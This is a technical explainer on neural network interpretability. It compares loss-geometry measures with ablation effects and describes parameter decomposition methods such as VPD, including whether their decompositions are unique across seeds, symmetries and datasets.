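The gain Fisher is specific to its component, but it measures the effect of slightly scaling the component's output, and ablation scales that same output to zero. Its high correlation with ablation effects therefore shows that small and complete ablations agree, but it is weak evidence that the geometry of the individual weights reveals a component's role. One advantage of the gain Fisher for comparing equivalent weights is that a change of basis between a head's value and output matrices leaves it unchanged, whereas the same change can alter the Fisher trace.

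The direction count is also specific to its component, but inside the circuit it was only weakly correlated with changes in ablation effects. The correlation was 0.09 for the 26 components inside the circuit and 0.47 for the 118 outside it. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components became more important along directions that the task already constrained. They illustrate this with a one-parameter model whose output is normally distributed with mean sθ and variance 1, where θ = 1. The LLC is 1/2 for every positive s, but setting θ to zero gives a KL divergence of s²/2, which is 0.5 for s = 1 and 50 for s = 10.

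Fisher traces also failed to capture redundancy between components. Removing all eight first-layer heads together had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not with the joint effect (0.03). Another measure, of how pairs of components interact, weakly tracked the non-additive part of joint ablations. Its median correlations were 0.14 to 0.16 for circuit pairs on three new sets of strings, compared with about 0.05 for other pairs.

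At the final checkpoint, LLC estimates ranked the 144 components much as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text with brackets, where Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit. They studied one model and one artificial task, so it is unclear how well the agreement would hold for other mechanisms.

### Locating a mechanism and choosing between accounts

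Geometry can suggest where to look for a mechanism and when it formed, as it did for the induction head that specialized in code. It can also count against an account that implies something about sensitivity. For example, if two components handle entirely separate inputs, the model's output on any one input should not be sensitive to small changes in both. A nonzero mixed entry in their Fisher matrix would therefore refute the claim that their inputs are separate.

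Rival accounts of the same weights often make no such conflicting predictions. The loss surface is the same whether we call the duplicate tanh neurons one mechanism or two, so measuring it can't settle the question. Researchers would first have to agree on a rule, for example that neurons belong to one mechanism if output weight can be shifted between them without changing the loss. Geometry could then show which neurons satisfy the rule, but researchers would need other reasons for adopting it. Parameter decomposition methods, which split a network's weights into parts, rely on rules of this kind.

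## How do parameter decomposition methods split weights into mechanisms?

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, whereas most attempts to break a network into understandable parts start from its activations. A sparse autoencoder, for example, describes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. A transcoder imitates a layer using a wider layer in which only a few units are active at once. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* because activations are the results of a computation, and a list of their directions doesn't explain how the weights produce them. The researchers look for mechanisms in the parameters because training stores what a network learns there.

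A transcoder can also compute functions that the original layer could not, so its units may correspond to nothing in the network. Any sum of parameter components is a possible setting of the original network's weights. A vector in parameter space can include weights from several neurons, attention heads or layers. Braun and colleagues imagine a network in which neurons scattered over several layers store the fact that the sky is blue. They argue that a single vector in parameter space holds this fact, and that removing the vector would not change the output on inputs that don't need the fact.

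### Four requirements

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set out four requirements for parameter components:

1. The components add up to the network's weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. We can ablate the components that an input doesn't need, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
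4. Each component is as simple as possible.

The sum requirement means the components must add up to one particular setting of the weights. If they only had to reproduce the network's behaviour, they might add up to a different but equivalent setting. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as a single component, since that would satisfy the other three requirements.

It is less obvious why we should be able to ablate the unneeded components in any combination, and not just all at once. Suppose a network computes f(x) = 2x, and the data are x = 1, 2 and 3. We invent one component of value 2 for each data point and say that the network needs it only on that point. We then add a component of −4 that no input needs, so that the total is 2 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 2. If we remove all the unneeded components on each input, the remaining one gives the right output every time. But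 on x = 1 we could keep the component for x = 2 and remove the other two unneeded ones. The weight is then 4, and the output is 4 instead of 2.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe the general version. One can make up a component for every data point that gives the network's output on that point, then add a leftover component so that all the components sum to the original weights. This produces a lookup table of the dataset, which can be built without examining the network's internals and explains nothing about how the network computes. Removing only some of the unneeded components would expose the problem, but removing all of them together would not.

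Ablation in any combination also lets us combine explanations of different inputs. If one set of components is enough for input x₁ and another is enough for x₂, the network should give the right output on both inputs when it has both sets, because the extra components don't make either output wrong.

The split neuron has two copies of ReLU(x), with output weights 3 and −1. If each output weight is its own component, the network needs both for every positive x, because removing either one changes the output. If the pair (3, −1) is one component, the network needs only that component. The requirements therefore favour treating the copies as one mechanism, although splitting the pair into a component (1, 1) and a never-needed component (2, −2) would satisfy them equally well.

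### Attribution-based decomposition

The method that Braun and colleagues published in January 2025 gives every component P_c as many numbers as the network has weights. It starts from random components and improves them by gradient descent. For each batch of inputs, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, keeps the components with the largest estimates, and runs the network with only their sum as its weights. The number of components to keep, k, is a setting that the researcher chooses. Training minimizes three losses:

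- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of all the components.
- The minimality loss is the difference between the original output and the output from the selected components.
- The simplicity loss adds up |λ|^p over the singular values λ of every matrix in the selected components, with p between 0 and 1. This roughly penalizes the matrices' ranks.

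They tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One was the toy model of superposition, which squeezes five inputs into two hidden numbers and then tries to recover them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Most inputs are zero on any one example, and each nonzero input uses only its own column of W, so the expected mechanisms are the five columns. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, would give at most two pieces because W has rank 2. The method found five components whose directions almost exactly matched the columns (average cosine similarity 0.998), but they were about 11% too short.

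Another network had to compute x + ReLU(x) for 100 separate inputs with only 50 neurons. The method found a component for each input, spread over many neurons, but some components also helped compute the output for a second input. When Braun and colleagues divided the 50 neurons between two layers, the components spanned both layers and there were more errors of this kind.

The method is hard to scale because every component takes up as much memory as the whole network. The results depend heavily on k, which nobody would know in advance for a real model. Gradients can also be poor estimates of the effects of ablation.

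### Stochastic decomposition

In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced whole parameter vectors with rank-one subcomponents of single matrices:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

A subcomponent multiplies U_c by the dot product of its input with V_c and adds the result to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, so the method can still find the five columns in the toy model.

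The method also does without k. Small auxiliary networks, trained at the same time, predict each subcomponent's causal importance g_c, from 0 to 1, on each input. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)·r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays whole. One with importance 0 can end up anywhere between fully removed and fully present, so training tests many combinations of partial ablations.

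A smaller version of the toy model, with three inputs, two hidden numbers and no bias, shows what the masks do. The columns w₁, w₂ and w₃ of W have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. The input is (0.8, 0, 0).

1. The matrix W turns the input into 0.8·w₁. The other two columns multiply zeros, so their masks have no effect.
2. The matrix Wᵀ takes the dot product of this vector with each column, which gives 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. ReLU turns these into the original output, (0.8, 0, 0).
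3. Suppose the predicted importances of the three subcomponents of Wᵀ are 1, 0 and 0, and the random numbers are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2. The masks are then 1, 0.7 and 0.2.
4. With these masks, the three dot products become 0.8, −0.28 and −0.08. ReLU again gives (0.8, 0, 0), so the ablation did no harm.

If the predicted importance of the needed subcomponent were only 0.5, its mask would be 0.5 + 0.5·0.3 = 0.65. The output would fall to 0.52, and training would raise the importance to reduce the error. A penalty on the sum of |g_c|^p pushes importances down, so they should stay high only where the network needs the subcomponent. The full loss combines this penalty with the faithfulness loss and two reconstruction losses, one for masking every matrix at once and one for masking a single matrix at a time.

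On the toy model of superposition, the subcomponents matched the directions of the true columns to three decimal places and their lengths to within about 1%. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a 2 × 2 identity matrix in the middle of the network. The method could use up to 20 subcomponents for the identity matrix but used only two, the fewest that can sum to a rank-2 matrix. Attribution-based decomposition failed on this network.

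In the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, both methods split the neurons' input weights into 100 pieces, one for each function, but they split the output weights differently. Attribution-based decomposition found 100 components, whereas stochastic decomposition found 50 subcomponents that were active together, which suggests a single mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the attribution-based result was wrong because k was badly chosen. But they had not been sure of the right answer beforehand, so the toy model was not an independent check for the output weights. Stochastic decomposition also split these weights into about 100 pieces when the penalty on importance was too strong, although the reconstruction was then worse.

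Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied stochastic decomposition to a two-layer attention model trained on a task that needs an induction head. In the expected solution, a token first records what came before it, and a later token then uses that record to find the right token to copy. The method recovered this circuit, with one subcomponent in each query and key matrix. The value matrix in the second layer had 11 subcomponents, probably because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128. The decomposed model's outputs closely matched the original's, but its attention in the first layer differed noticeably, perhaps at positions that don't affect the answer.

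### Worst-case masks

Random masks can miss serious errors because small effects tend to cancel. Suppose 100 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each add 0.01 to an output and another 100 each subtract 0.01. Random masks typically change the total by about 0.04, but a mask that keeps the first 100 and removes the other 100 changes it by 1.

The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, therefore also searches for the most harmful masks. It adjusts the numbers r_c by gradient ascent to make the masked network's output as different as possible from the original, while training the decomposition to keep that difference small. The search cannot change the mask of a subcomponent with importance 1. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without this search, they could find masks that made the output worse than random guessing.

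The search can also be too strict. In a network with many overlapping circuits, each inactive circuit may add a little noise, and an unrestricted search could combine all the noise of one sign, as in the example above. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate a decomposition using a search restricted to the same r_c for a given subcomponent on every input in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit coincidences in a single input.

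VPD also adds a frequency penalty, because a rank-one matrix isn't always a simple mechanism. Two unrelated pieces that share a reading or writing direction can add up to a single rank-one matrix, and Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such mergers. Let s_c be the sum of |g_c|^p over all N token positions in a batch. The penalty is

(1/N) · Σ_c s_c · log₂(1 + s_c)

A subcomponent with importance 1 at eight positions contributes 8·log₂9 ≈ 25.4 to the sum in the frequency penalty. Two subcomponents, each with importance 1 at four positions, together contribute 2·4·log₂5 ≈ 18.6. Splitting the subcomponent this way therefore lowers the frequency penalty but leaves the ordinary importance penalty unchanged.

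The complete loss has five terms. In the table, "leftover" means the difference between a weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. VPD treats this difference as an extra component with importance 0, so the network must work with or without it.

| Loss term | What it penalizes | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changed output under the most harmful masks found | 0.5 |
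| Stochastic reconstruction | Changed output under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | Many needed subcomponents per position | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Subcomponents needed at many positions | 0.0001 |
| Leftover | Subcomponents that don't add up to the weights | 10,000,000 |

The coefficients are not comparable because the terms have very different sizes. Bushnaq and colleagues chose some of the coefficients by trial and error, and say they have no general measure of how simple a component is. The frequency penalty is one of several possible choices.

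### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They split its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 38,912 subcomponents but left the embedding matrices whole. By the end of training, 9,972 subcomponents were still alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. An average of 205 had an importance above zero at each token position. That is about 2% of the live subcomponents, or between eight and nine per matrix, although the matrices can have rank up to 768.

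A single large transformer predicts the importances. It has about 540 million weights, judging by its listed dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It could easily do some of the explained model's computation itself, for example by switching on a different made-up subcomponent for each kind of input. Random and worst-case masks are meant to prevent this by repeatedly turning the unselected subcomponents back on.

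The next table shows how well the decomposed model predicts held-out text under different masks, with the leftovers removed. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
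| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Small increases in loss look large when measured in compute, because a model improves slowly late in training. The gap of 0.01 between the first two rows counts as nearly a fifth of the compute. But the losses also show that the selected subcomponents leave something out. Keeping only those with importance above zero raises the loss by 0.23, which means a perplexity about 26% higher. Random masks raise the loss less because they leave the other subcomponents partly in place, so those subcomponents must contribute something. Longer adversarial searches also find masks that raise the loss far more than any in the table.

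Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four feed-forward layers at once. With the usual training for each method, VPD gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when they trained and tested the methods on the same objectives.

Many subcomponents have recognizable roles. In the second layer, for example, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each spread over several attention heads, are active at nearly every position and interact most strongly when two tokens are close together. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating any other query subcomponent had no comparable effect. This supports the claim that the model attends to recent tokens through a mechanism that spans several heads.

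A mechanism may need several subcomponents from different matrices, so the 9,972 live subcomponents do not correspond one-to-one to mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group subcomponents that are often important together, but they rarely used the groups in their analysis because most subcomponents made sense individually. The grouping method combines only subcomponents that are important at the same token position, so it can miss mechanisms whose parts act at different positions.

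### Other ways to decompose

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces a method that splits gradients instead of weights. For each input, the method computes a gradient that measures how changing the weights slightly would move the output towards or away from the output on another, randomly chosen input. It then learns a set of low-rank directions in parameter space, a few of which should be enough to reconstruct each gradient.

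On the toy model of superposition, the directions were almost parallel to the expected ones, but the reconstruction error for the gradients was 19%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the error to interference between inputs that are active together. The directions have arbitrary signs and don't have to add up to the network's weights. They describe the effects of small changes to the trained weights, which may differ from the effect of removing a mechanism completely.

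In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) keep VPD's masks but decompose only what the model needs for chosen inputs. The rest of each matrix stays undivided. It remains active on all other text, but the adversarial search can ablate it on the chosen inputs. From the four-layer model above, they extracted 1,638 subcomponents that handle CSS, a language for styling web pages, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model with only these subcomponents predicted CSS much as the original did, but failed on other programming languages and on English.

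They also tested the method on a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". After they swapped the writing directions of two pairs of subcomponents, the model gave each library the other's abbreviation, and its output on other text changed little. This is stronger evidence than good reconstruction, because the components were not trained to work after such a swap.

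Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a matrix has many possible decompositions, and that one can't tell from the weights alone which one the model uses on real inputs. Their method therefore ties each rank-one component to one feature of the activations and trains the active components to reproduce the matrix's output. They applied it to single matrices in models with up to 8 billion parameters. In a test on a matrix from Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, a judge model had to pick, from five text examples, the one that did not activate a given component. It picked correctly 62% of the time for components from their method and 20% of the time for components from VPD, which is no better than chance.

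Cao and colleagues left out VPD's losses for matching the components' sum to the original weights and for ablating components in arbitrary combinations, because these had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their components may therefore be easier to interpret, but the training loss doesn't directly penalize narrow, made-up components like those in the lookup table.

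## Do these methods find one decomposition or many?

Even a 2 × 2 identity matrix can have one best decomposition or infinitely many, depending on the inputs it receives. The matrix leaves an input (x₁, x₂) unchanged. It has rank 2, so any decomposition into rank-one pieces needs at least two. Under the requirements described earlier, each input should need as few pieces as possible, and removing any combination of the others should not change the output.

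### One matrix, four datasets

Suppose every input has the form (x₁, 0) or (0, x₂). The obvious decomposition has one piece that copies the first coordinate and another that copies the second, so each input needs only one piece.

No other rank-one split does as well. If inputs of the form (x₁, 0) don't need a piece UVᵀ, removing it must leave their output unchanged, so the first entry of its reading vector V must be zero. Now suppose each kind of input needs only one piece. If both kinds needed the same piece, every other piece would have V = 0 and contribute nothing, leaving a single rank-one piece, which cannot equal the identity. So the two kinds need different pieces, one that reads only x₁ and one that reads only x₂. These add up to the identity only if each writes only to the coordinate it reads.

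A split along the diagonals gives two pieces, one with rows (½, ½) and (½, ½) and the other with rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½). On the input (1, 0), the first piece contributes (½, ½) and the second contributes (½, −½), so the network needs both.

If both coordinates vary freely on every input, any two directions that span the plane give an equally good split. Almost every input needs both pieces whichever directions we choose, so VPD's frequency penalty doesn't favor one split over another.

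| Inputs | Best split | Pieces needed per input | Number of best splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate at a time | Along the coordinates | 1 | One |
| One diagonal at a time | Along the diagonals | 1 | One |
| One at a time of three directions, 120° apart | Along any two of the three | 4/3 on average | Three |
| Both coordinates vary freely | Along any basis | 2 | Infinitely many |

In the third row, the directions satisfy v₃ = −v₁ − v₂. One best split has a piece for v₁ and a piece for v₂, and inputs along v₃ need both. An equally good split could instead leave out the piece for v₁ or v₂ and build that direction from the other two. The sparsity requirement therefore forces an arbitrary choice of which direction gets no piece of its own, although all three play the same role in the matrix.

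Every row of the table has the same weights and the same function. So the weights alone can't determine the decomposition, and the data must be part of the evidence.

Real data usually fall between these cases. Suppose a share q of the inputs uses both coordinates, and the rest use only one, each equally often. The coordinate split needs 1 + q pieces per input on average. The closest competitors, in which only one of the two pieces reads a single coordinate, need 1.5 + 0.5q. The difference is (1 − q)/2, or 0.05 pieces per input when q is 0.9. The best split is still unique, but a training run could easily miss it.

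Bushnaq and colleagues encountered the tied case when they applied stochastic decomposition to the toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. The 50 subcomponents of its output matrix looked noisy because each lined up with many inputs. They argue that this doesn't matter, since the subcomponents are always active together and add up to the right matrix.

For a matrix of rank r whose pieces are always active together, the possible splits form a family with r² − r dimensions. Each split comes from a choice of basis, which is specified by an invertible r × r matrix. That matrix has r² degrees of freedom, but r of them only change the lengths of the basis vectors, which doesn't change the pieces. The family has 2 dimensions for the 2 × 2 identity and 2,450 for a matrix of rank 50. If we group the 50 pieces into one component, every split gives the same component, so the sum is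 identifiable even though the individual pieces are not.

The method was more consistent where one decomposition should be best. It recovered the columns of the toy model of superposition from different random seeds. In deeper toy networks, with neurons spread over two or three layers, the results depended on the seed, possibly because some seeds gave unfavourable starting values.

The split of the rank-50 matrix into about 100 pieces under a strong importance penalty was largely an artefact of masks becoming slightly negative. When Bushnaq and colleagues prevented this in their later work on VPD, most of the extra splitting disappeared.

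### Pieces that are never active together

A decomposition can be ambiguous when the parts always work together, as with the identity matrix, but also when rank-one pieces never work together. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the second case with a theoretical construction called ping pong superposition, which fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers 21 neurons wide. Only one circuit is active at a time, and the circuits come in groups of eight that share origin or target neurons.

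If eight circuits write to the same direction u and read from v₁ to v₈, their sum is

u·v₁ᵀ + … + u·v₈ᵀ = u·(v₁ + … + v₈)ᵀ

which is again a rank-one matrix. An input that needs any one of the eight circuits needs the merged piece, so the number of pieces per input is one either way. The importance penalty is therefore the same for 8 merged pieces as for 64 separate ones. Partial mergers tie as well, and there are 4,140 ways to divide just one group of eight.

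The frequency penalty breaks this tie in favor of the separate pieces. If the eight circuits are equally common, each separate piece is active an eighth as often as the merged one, which lowers the penalty by nearly log₂8 = 3 per active position. Bushnaq and colleagues saw apparent mergers in practice, in which some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the input's dot product with the reading direction was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

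The separate circuits score better only because of a penalty the researchers chose. A rule that minimized the total number of pieces would select the 8 merged ones.

### How symmetry acts on a decomposition

Many settings of the weights compute the same function, but each supplies a decomposition of its own weights, not of the original ones.

Let g be a universal symmetry that acts linearly on the parameters, as neuron swaps, rescalings and changes of basis inside attention heads all do. If the components θ_c add up to θ, then the transformed components gθ_c add up to gθ. For any masks m_c and any input x,

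f(Σ_c m_c·gθ_c, x) = f(g(Σ_c m_c·θ_c), x) = f(Σ_c m_c·θ_c, x)

The first step uses linearity, and the second works because a universal symmetry preserves the network's function at every parameter setting, including the masked ones. The two decompositions therefore respond identically to every ablation, and the components needed for a given input in one correspond to those needed in the other.

A symmetry g gives a second decomposition of θ itself only if gθ = θ, and few symmetries leave a trained network's weights unchanged. Rescaling a neuron by a factor other than 1 changes its weights unless they are all zero. Multiplying a full-rank query matrix W_Q by M changes it unless M is the identity. Swapping two neurons changes the network's weights unless the neurons are identical.

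Take the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(x), whose two neurons both have input weight 1 and output weight 1. We keep the input weights as one component and split the output weights:

(1, 1) = (2, 0) + (−1, 1)

The second piece contributes −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x) = 0 for every input, so we can remove any fraction of it without changing the network's output. Swapping the neurons gives a different decomposition of the same weights, (0, 2) + (1, −1), which meets the requirements equally well.

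The swap relates these two decompositions, but they belong to a larger family. For any number t, we can write (1, 1) as (1 + t, 1 − t) + (−t, t). This freedom comes from the neurons' equal activations, which also allow output weight to move between them. More generally, if a change to the weights never affects the output under any permitted mask, we can add it to one component and subtract it from another. If the components are rank-one subcomponents, they must also remain rank-one after this change. Degenerate directions that depend on the data can therefore make a decomposition ambiguous even when no symmetry leaves the weights unchanged.

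Training may not treat equivalent networks alike either, because some parts of these methods depend on more than the masked outputs:

- **Reconstruction, importance and frequency losses** stay the same if the corresponding components have the same importances. The rank of each piece stays the same too.
- **The penalty on leftovers** is a sum of squares, so permutations, sign flips and rotations preserve it, but rescaling doesn't. If we multiply a neuron's input weights by 10, a leftover of 0.01 becomes 0.1 and its penalty grows 100-fold.
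- **The simplicity loss** of Braun and colleagues depends on singular values, so rotations preserve it but rescaling generally doesn't.
- **The network that predicts causal importance** in VPD receives hidden activations, which a change of basis can alter. It might learn the same predictions from the new activations, but training need not find them.

Attribution-based decomposition avoids the problem in one step, when it scores components. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey, one of the method's developers, told Filan that it scores a component using an inner product between the component and the gradient. Like path normalization, this inner product doesn't change when we rescale a neuron.

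### Five runs on the same language model

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD on their four-layer language model five times, changing only the random seed. To compare two runs, they matched each piece from one run with the most similar piece in the other and averaged the cosine similarities. An average of 1 would mean that every piece had a counterpart identical to it except possibly in length.

They did the same for ordinary per-layer transcoders and for cross-layer transcoders, whose units can also write to later layers.

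| What they compared | Mean best-match cosine | Same, before training |
|---|---|---|
| VPD writing vectors, U | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD reading vectors, V | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD rank-one matrices, UVᵀ | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD components made of several subcomponents | 0.32 | Not given |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 | Not given |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 | Not given |
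| Per-layer transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 | Not given |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.61 | Not given |

The runs agree much more than random starting points do but are far from finding the same pieces. The score for whole rank-one matrices is lower because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines between their writing vectors and between their reading vectors. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.48 × 0.52 ≈ 0.25, close to the measured 0.28.

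An average of 0.28 could mean that every piece has a loose counterpart, or that about 27% of the pieces have exact counterparts while the rest match no better than at random. The second case would be much better, because researchers could then keep the pieces that recur.

The comparison with transcoders depends on how the transcoders are trained. VPD and the transcoders that match poorly are trained to reproduce the model's final output. The more consistent transcoders are trained to reproduce each layer's activations, including any variation that later layers ignore. This stricter target leaves fewer choices, but it doesn't guarantee that the units are parts of the original computation.

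Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these scores. They think there may be a space of optimal components that are all faithful to the network, rather than a single correct set of mechanisms. Their reason is that neural networks seem highly degenerate, which helps them learn because a good solution is easier to find when there are many.

That reason is mostly about how many settings of the weights work well, but all five runs decomposed the same fixed setting. By the symmetry argument, having many equivalent weights does not by itself give one network many decompositions. Degeneracy could still do so through weight changes that make no difference on the data, as in the example with two identical neurons.

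Sharkey was also undecided when Filan asked whether the method finds a decomposition that is already there or just constructs the neatest one. He pointed out that even the designer of a toy network might prefer the intended explanation only because it is shorter and simpler. On that view, two equally short descriptions could both be right.

### A stable number of pieces

The number of live subcomponents was much more consistent than the subcomponents themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents as in their main decomposition, from about 19,500 to 156,000. In every case, between 6,500 and 7,000 were alive, meaning they were active at least once per million tokens. This count is lower than the 9,972 given earlier, which came from a threshold on average importance. Sparsity and reconstruction quality also stayed about the same.

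Transcoders used nearly all their units, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. This is a sign of feature splitting, in which a larger transcoder replaces one broad unit with several narrow ones. VPD tries to prevent splitting by requiring that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, and its stable count is good evidence that extra capacity doesn't cause splitting in VPD.

The number of pieces can be stable even when the pieces themselves are not, as the 2×2 identity matrix shows. When both coordinates vary freely, every minimal split of the matrix has exactly two pieces, but they can point in infinitely many directions. The number of live pieces also depends on the chosen penalties, so it isn't a reliable count of the model's mechanisms.

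Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for feature splitting directly. They counted two pieces as a match if their writing vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of units had more than one match in the larger one. In the smallest VPD run, only 2.7% of live subcomponents had more than one match in the largest run.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the live count. Even between runs of the same size, the average best match for VPD's writing vectors was 0.48, which is below the threshold. A subcomponent with no match can't have two, so we would expect a low percentage whether or not VPD splits mechanisms. A fairer test would include only subcomponents with at least one match.

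### Why might the runs disagree?

If several subcomponents are always active together, different runs could split the same mechanism along different bases. Comparing pieces one at a time would then understate how similar the runs are. Suppose one run splits the 2×2 identity matrix along the coordinate axes and another splits it along the diagonals. The best-match cosine is 0.71 for the vectors and 0.5 for the rank-one pieces, although the pieces from each run add up to the same matrix. For two random orthonormal bases in 50 dimensions, these scores fall to about 0.35 and 0.13.

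Grouping the subcomponents should solve this problem, but in the seed test it raised the score only from 0.28 to 0.32. This counts against basis freedom within groups as the main explanation but doesn't rule it out, because Bushnaq and colleagues had not tuned the grouping method carefully, and different runs could have grouped similar subcomponents differently.

Research on sparse autoencoders gives some support to basis freedom. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, varying only the starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature in another run.

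About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable features were less important. Removing four times as many of them, to compensate for their lower activity, still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable ones.

The main directions spanned by the unstable features in one run also described the unstable features in other runs well. To test whether basis freedom could produce this pattern, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but a feature from the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time.

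This shows that a reproducible subspace can contain features that are not individually identifiable. But in GPT-2, the effective dimension of the unstable features was about 60% of that of the whole space, so sharing a subspace is a much looser constraint there than in the artificial example. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that basis freedom explains every unstable feature. A similar study of VPD could compare the subspaces that its pieces span in different runs.

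Imperfect optimization is another likely cause. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful ways to ablate subcomponents that VPD had marked as unneeded. The next table gives the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the ablated model's.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that guessed uniformly among all 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the ablated model does much worse than this because it gives extremely low probabilities to tokens that are likely under the original model. The decomposition violates the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, so the five runs may be different approximations to a solution that none of them reached.

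Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that VPD decomposed the second layer badly. This layer had only 848 live subcomponents in the main decomposition, while the other layers had between 1,943 and 3,709. Its feed-forward subcomponents also interacted with one another unusually often.

If runs disagree because optimization is imperfect, those with lower loss should agree more. If the cause is basis freedom, many decompositions tie, and runs could all reach the lowest possible loss and still disagree. For sparse autoencoders, Gerasimov and colleagues found that more training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. Longer training alone did not eliminate the instability, though a better training method might still reduce it.

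A more consistent method can also be less accurate. In the same study, only 0.3% to 0.6% of the features from an older type of sparse autoencoder were unstable, but that type explained less of the variation in the activations than the main type did at similar sparsity. A perfect score on a seed test wouldn't show that a method's pieces are correct, because the method could return the same wrong pieces for every seed.

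It is also unclear how robust a decomposition has to be, since an unrestricted adversarial search can be too strict. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to ablations that people would realistically perform, on inputs they care about. For example, the model should still behave normally on other subjects after someone removes its biology-related subcomponents. This is sensible for practical work, but it makes the set of acceptable decompositions depend on how people plan to use them.

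The choice of test affects explanations of individual predictions too, even when the decomposition stays fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how the model predicts a closing angle bracket in a short mathematical expression. They found a circuit of 14 subcomponents that predicted the bracket correctly when all the others were removed. The same circuit failed completely when they restored combinations of the other subcomponents chosen to be harmful. A circuit had to be much larger to withstand such combinations.

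Removing two of the small circuit's subcomponents from the original model still lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.046. So a subcomponent can have a real and specific effect even if the list of subcomponents in the explanation depends on the test.

### Do mechanisms add up in the weights?

All these methods assume that the weights of a network's mechanisms add up to the weights of the whole network. Critics object that real mechanisms may share weights in ways that no sum can express.

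Their simplest example is the matrix 5I, which multiplies two-dimensional vectors by 5. Suppose the network represents three features in this plane, along unit vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃ that are 120 degrees apart. The matrix can't be split into one piece per feature, 5·v_i·v_iᵀ, that multiplies that feature by 5, because the three pieces add up to 7.5I instead of 5I.

Defenders of the methods reply that the matrix contains one mechanism, not three. It applies the same operation to the whole plane, and no change to its four entries would stop it from handling v₁ without also changing how it handles v₂ or v₃. A matrix can't contain more independent mechanisms than it has entries, even though a layer can represent far more features than it has dimensions. The reply is convincing for this matrix, although the earlier table showed that a sparsity penalty on rank-one pieces can still favour splitting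 it along two of the three features.

A second objection concerns neurons that serve several mechanisms. One example is the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), with inputs in which only one coordinate is nonzero at a time. A mechanism for x₁ needs the first weight and the bias of −0.5, and a mechanism for x₂ needs the second weight and the same bias. If both mechanisms include the full bias, their biases add up to −1 instead of the neuron's −0.5.

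We can fix this by making the bias a separate component that every input needs, as Bushnaq and colleagues did in their toy models. The components then add up correctly, but neither input's computation is a single component any more.

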